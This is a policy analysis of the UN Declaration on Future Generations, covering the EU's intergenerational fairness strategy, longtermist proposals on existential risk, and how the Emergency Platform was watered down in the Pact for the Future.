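Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal group of states that promotes the cause at the UN. The two countries also ran a series of discussions on the Declaration with Kenya and the School of International Futures. The fifth, held at the Dutch mission in New York on 18 July 2025, was about UN80 (School of International Futures, *The DFG and the UN80 Initiative*, 2025). These efforts keep diplomats who already care about the subject engaged with it. The group cannot commit other governments or provide funding, but its members are the obvious governments to ask if the next Secretary-General wants support for an envoy.

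### The European Commission's strategy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has moved faster, adopting its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026. It presents the strategy as the EU's contribution to the Pact. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, is responsible for the strategy.

The strategy commits the Commission to use foresight and impact assessments when making policy. It also adds the "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effect on young people, to the EU's formal rules for preparing legislation. Other parts cover education, jobs, housing, health care, inheritance taxes and regions in decline. The Commission also promises an Intergenerational Fairness Index to measure inequality between generations, and a progress report in early 2028, timed for the UN review.

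Tilbury, who advises the Commission on related subjects, finds the contrast with the UN "particularly striking". The EU has a named official and a date for reporting back, while the UN has only the date. But the Commission can propose laws to 27 members already bound by common rules, whereas Guterres could only ask 193 governments for money.

The strategy's affordable housing measures and Youth Check are mainly for young people alive now, who are not future generations in the Declaration's sense. Its foresight work and impact assessments could serve people not yet born, if officials look far enough ahead. An index of inequality between living age groups would measure little of what people born in 2100 will inherit. The Commission could therefore report real success in 2028 on fairness between today's young and old while having done little of what the Declaration calls for on behalf of later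 generations.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 after ten years. The General Assembly appoints his successor on the Security Council's recommendation. On 4 December the Council had not agreed on a candidate, and eight were under consideration, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

The next Secretary-General will inherit finished terms of reference for an envoy but no agreed funding, and will have about 20 months before the review. They can appoint an envoy, as Guterres could, or drop the idea.

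## What did longtermists want from the UN, and what became of the proposals on existential risk?

Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They wanted the UN's work for future generations to centre on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. States mentioned existential risks in the Pact's opening but left them out of the Declaration's principles, commitments and actions. The most concrete proposal, an Emergency Platform for global crises, shrank to a request that the Secretary-General consider how the UN could respond better.

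### Longtermist advice to the UN

The clearest link between longtermists and the UN is Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. Ord wrote about the subject for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2020* and then advised on *Our Common Agenda* as an outside expert. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Both points appear in *Our Common Agenda*. Ord said afterwards that he had never imagined finding so many such proposals in a single UN document. Other longtermists welcomed its language in September 2021 but doubted that states would act on it, because ambitious talk at the UN often produces no results.

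Ord then helped to write a more detailed set of requests with Thomas Hale, who studies public policy at Oxford, Finlay Moorhouse, an Oxford researcher, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who runs the American think tank New America. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) asked for a short text with four themes: a sustainable planet, responsible use of emerging technology, existential risks and long-term development. It took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is under 1,800 words, as a model of brevity, and warned drafters against stringing together "parochial interests and pet issues".

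They gave two main reasons for including existential risk. Each country does too little to reduce it, because a country that acts pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, and future generations, who have the most to lose, cannot object. They argued that a low probability does not justify inaction, because people wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end safely, and a small yearly risk adds up over several lifetimes. Their examples were nuclear war, extreme climate change, advanced biotechnology and powerful AI systems that do not share human values.

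Hale and colleagues also wanted a body to gather expert evidence on new technologies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. They asked for a forum for governments and proposed that states review the Declaration's principles about every 25 years. They preferred a High Commissioner to a Special Envoy because a commissioner would have more independence and resources.

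The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, responded to Guterres's policy briefs. In *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1*, Estier (2023) connected sustainable development with preventing global shocks and existential catastrophes. Estier supported the envoy and the Declaration and asked for a more ambitious Futures Lab.

A later Oxford paper, *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* (Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva, 2024), argued for an envoy and a forum as ways to help countries with sustainable development and to stop injustice passing from one generation to the next. It did not mention existential risk. This may have been a tactical choice, since governments were negotiating by then, or it may have been because Ord and Moorhouse did not co-write the paper.

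Little is on record about who paid for this work. The January 2023 brief lists no funder. The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Stockholm, funded a study of the Emergency Platform, *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman 2024), and had no editorial role. But Peter Hoffman, a scholar of the UN and humanitarian aid, does not argue from longtermism.

It is also hard to show that longtermists changed anything. Guterres traced the envoy to Ban Ki-moon's 2013 proposal. UNESCO's 1997 declaration had already warned that the existence of humankind was under threat. The elements paper of September 2022 already contained the definition of future generations that the Oxford brief asked for four months later. Ord's advice came early enough to influence *Our Common Agenda*, but to show that it made the difference, we would need to see drafts from before and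 after he gave it and know what the other advisers recommended.

### "Existential" in two senses

Guterres used the word "existential" inconsistently, but in the chapter on major risks in the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda*, he used it much as Ord does. He wrote that with nuclear weapons "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction", and that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals had added further dangers. He wanted better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but thought governments should act without waiting to agree on them.

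Elsewhere in the report, he called the ability to spread large-scale disinformation "an existential risk to humanity". Some longtermists objected to this use of the term. Disinformation could lead governments to mishandle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, but it is hard to see how it could end humanity by itself. The report also uses the word "long-termism" in a passage on helping governments plan ahead, but not to refer to the moral view. The shared vocabulary makes the views of the UN and the longtermists look more similar than they were.

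Guterres proposed two tools for major risks, the Emergency Platform and a regular global risk report. He wanted preparations that would work for any type of crisis, because the next one might be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack or a technology "gone awry". This makes sense for emergency response, but longtermists care most about prevention, since nobody can respond to extinction after it happens. The platform could have helped contain a disaster before it became existential, and the report could have warned of one, but neither would have made a dangerous technology safer.

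### How the Emergency Platform would have worked

Guterres set out the details in his second policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). A "complex global shock" is an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and has knock-on effects in several sectors. His two examples from this century were COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living.

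The platform would have no permanent staff or building. It would be a set of protocols, which the UN would use as follows:

1. The General Assembly gives the Secretary-General standing authority in advance, so that nobody has to wait for a vote during a crisis.
2. When a shock occurs, the Secretary-General considers how severe it is, how many people and countries it affects, how many sectors it involves, and whether existing bodies can cope.
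3. The Secretary-General consults the President of the Assembly, the countries and regional organisations concerned, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council.
4. The Secretary-General decides whether to convene a platform. UN agencies lend experts from a list prepared beforehand, and existing budgets cover the first costs.
5. Governments, agencies, development banks, companies, charities and researchers meet and promise money, staff or changes of policy. The Secretary-General reports regularly to the Assembly.
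6. The platform closes after a fixed period, unless the Secretary-General extends it.

Guterres described this as convening a platform "automatically", which is misleading. The brief sets no numerical threshold, so one official would decide, after consultation, when to convene one. The Assembly would have received reports but had no vote on whether to start, extend or close a particular platform.

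The brief also matched longtermist concerns less closely than the 2021 report did. Its list of possible shocks includes pandemics, biological incidents, environmental disasters, cyberattacks and events in outer space. It does not include nuclear war or AI, although a final entry for "unforeseen risks" could cover almost anything.

Guterres had already done something similar without new powers. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as champions, and the Assembly welcomed it the next month. The platform would have added speed and some authority over the rest of the UN system, because participating agencies and international financial institutions would have had to cooperate with the Secretary-General and report to him.

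### What states objected to

Delegations were positive about the idea of a platform in the first consultations, but asked what would activate it, who would belong to it and who would pay. They also wanted to avoid duplicating existing bodies. According to Hoffman, the strongest critics were members of the Group of 77 and China, though he mostly describes groups' views and does not quote individual states.

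Some countries in the Global South feared that a platform could become a way to intervene in their affairs. Fairness was another concern. Hoffman expected the Group of 77 and China to argue that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries. Debt crises, for instance, do far more damage in poor countries than in lending countries. Some members of the Group of 77 also wanted whoever caused a shock to pay more towards the response.

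Some other critics wanted fixed numerical triggers to keep politics out of the decision, while others worried that national averages would hide the people worst affected. Some said the platform would do too little because it came with no new money. Others considered it unnecessary because the Secretary-General could already bring governments together. The 2022 response group is evidence for this last objection, at least for crises that mainly require a meeting and good data.

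### From a platform to "approaches"

Successive drafts of the Pact followed these objections closely. In January 2024 the text encouraged the Secretary-General to write protocols and convene "an Emergency Platform". The May draft was stronger in one respect, since states would "request" him to convene platforms, but it made the name lower-case and plural to make clear that there would be no permanent body. In the July draft, states would request him only to develop protocols, in consultation with them. By late August, the draft also required him to present the protocols for states to consider, and a new sentence said that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock".

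Just before the summit, Hoffman still predicted that states would agree to some kind of coordination mechanism, but they did not. Action 54 in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with states. It contains no platform, protocols or trigger.

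States kept the definition of a complex global shock and a promise to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening them during crises. A future Secretary-General can therefore set up another group like the one Guterres set up in 2022, but will have no more power over agencies than he had.

The UN's online tracker lists two completed milestones under *Action 54(a)*. Guterres's office set up an internal task team, due by the end of April 2025, and prepared a short paper, due by the end of June, that maps existing mechanisms, proposes definitions and sets out a plan for involving states. The next step was to consult states in the last quarter of 2025. This work is preparatory, much like the terms of reference for the envoy, and does not change what would happen in a pandemic.

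### The global risk report

The other proposal needed less from governments. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres planned a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. The UN would draw on outside experts, the Futures Lab and existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise. It would also link each risk to the arrangements for governing it.

The proposal for a global risk report almost disappeared from the negotiations. The closest reference Hoffman could find in the August 2024 draft was a phrase about strengthening "futures thinking and foresight". But Guterres did not need states' approval for the report, and the UN issued a Global Risk Report in 2025. The proposal therefore did better than the platform, although the report does not oblige any government to act on its findings.

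### What reached the final texts

In the Pact's second paragraph, world leaders declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They do not define the term or say which risks they mean. Later actions in the Pact deal with some of the dangers separately, including nuclear weapons and the misuse of new technologies. The Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex, has a full section on governing AI but covers only non-military uses.

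In the Declaration, states promise to harness "existing, new and emerging technologies", reduce the associated risks, and invest in preparing for "future global shocks". Its principles, commitments and actions do not mention AI or existential risk. Governments could interpret the quoted phrases as covering engineered pandemics or unsafe AI, but they are not required to.

States clearly met only one of the Oxford brief's main requests, the one for a definition of future generations. They made one broad commitment on emerging technology and agreed to a single review instead of regular renewal of the principles. The declaration's long list of familiar UN goals is close to what Hale and colleagues had warned against.

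### The next century or all future people

Guterres and the longtermists also differed over whose interests to count. Under the United Nations report of 2021, the envoy would represent people "expected to be born over the coming century", whereas longtermists set no such limit. Hale and colleagues note that people alive today belong to roughly the 10,000th human generation, and they see no clear reason to rule out a similar number of generations to come.

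Suppose the UN can fund only one of two programmes. The first builds clinics that will save 100,000 people born over the next century and has no effect after that. The second makes laboratories safer and lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million.

The value of the second programme is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of future people at stake. For the coming century, the 2021 report's figure of 10.9 billion births is a reasonable approximation. If another 10,000 generations of 10 billion people each follow, the longtermist count is 100 trillion.

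| Who counts | Clinics | Safer laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| People born over the coming century | 100,000 lives | At most 10,900 expected lives |
| All future people | 100,000 lives | 100 million expected lives |

Someone who counts only the coming century should value the clinics about nine times as much as the laboratories, but a longtermist should value the laboratories a thousand times as much as the clinics. The longtermist would still choose the laboratories if humanity had only a little over ten more generations ahead.

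The result depends heavily on how much the laboratories would lower the risk, which nobody can measure. If they lowered it by one in a billion, the two programmes would be equal on the longtermist count, and with any smaller reduction the clinics would do more good. If they lowered it by one in 100,000, the expected benefit would be about 109,000 lives within the century, and both sides would choose the laboratories. The calculation also treats a person never coming to exist as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject.

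The Declaration's definition of future generations sets no time limit, so on this question it is closer to the longtermists than *Our Common Agenda* was. But states did not adopt the longtermists' conclusion that, because all future people count, preventing extinction should come first.

### The older campaigners

Most of the pressure for a UN voice for future generations came from outside longtermism. The World Future Council, a foundation in Hamburg, was campaigning for official guardians of future generations around the time of Rio+20 in 2012, years before the term "longtermism" was coined. The World Federalist Movement took up the subject because it had long wanted stronger international institutions, and the School of International Futures came to it through an interest in foresight and fairness between generations.

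These groups argue mainly from sustainable development and rights, and would probably reject the budget calculation above. Someone who thinks in terms of rights would ask whether each generation inherits a decent climate, health care and a say in its own affairs, and would not accept that a tiny change in existential risk could outweigh the benefits of a clinic. The Declaration's actions on foresight, impact assessment and coordination between ministries are much closer to this tradition than to longtermism, so if any outside movement can claim credit for them, these campaigners have the stronger claim.

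### Critics of longtermist influence

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's harshest critics, cited Ord's contribution to the 2021 report as evidence of how far its ideas had spread. Torres argues that if trillions of possible future people count as much as the living, almost any harm to people today can seem justified. The budget example illustrates this worry, because 100,000 lives look trivial in the longtermist count. The Group of 77 had a related concern when it asked for more on poverty in the Declaration.

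In partial reply, Hale and colleagues argue that governments spend far too little on the largest risks even if only people alive today count, because the first victims of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be people already alive. They also say that any declaration must start from present crises.

This reply works for policies that protect present and future people together, such as pandemic preparedness. It does not answer Torres where the interests of the two groups conflict, and the brief has no rule for deciding how much the living may have to give up. But the criticism overstates longtermist influence at the UN. States put eradicating poverty at the centre of the Pact, did not make preventing extinction a priority, and dropped the Emergency Platform.
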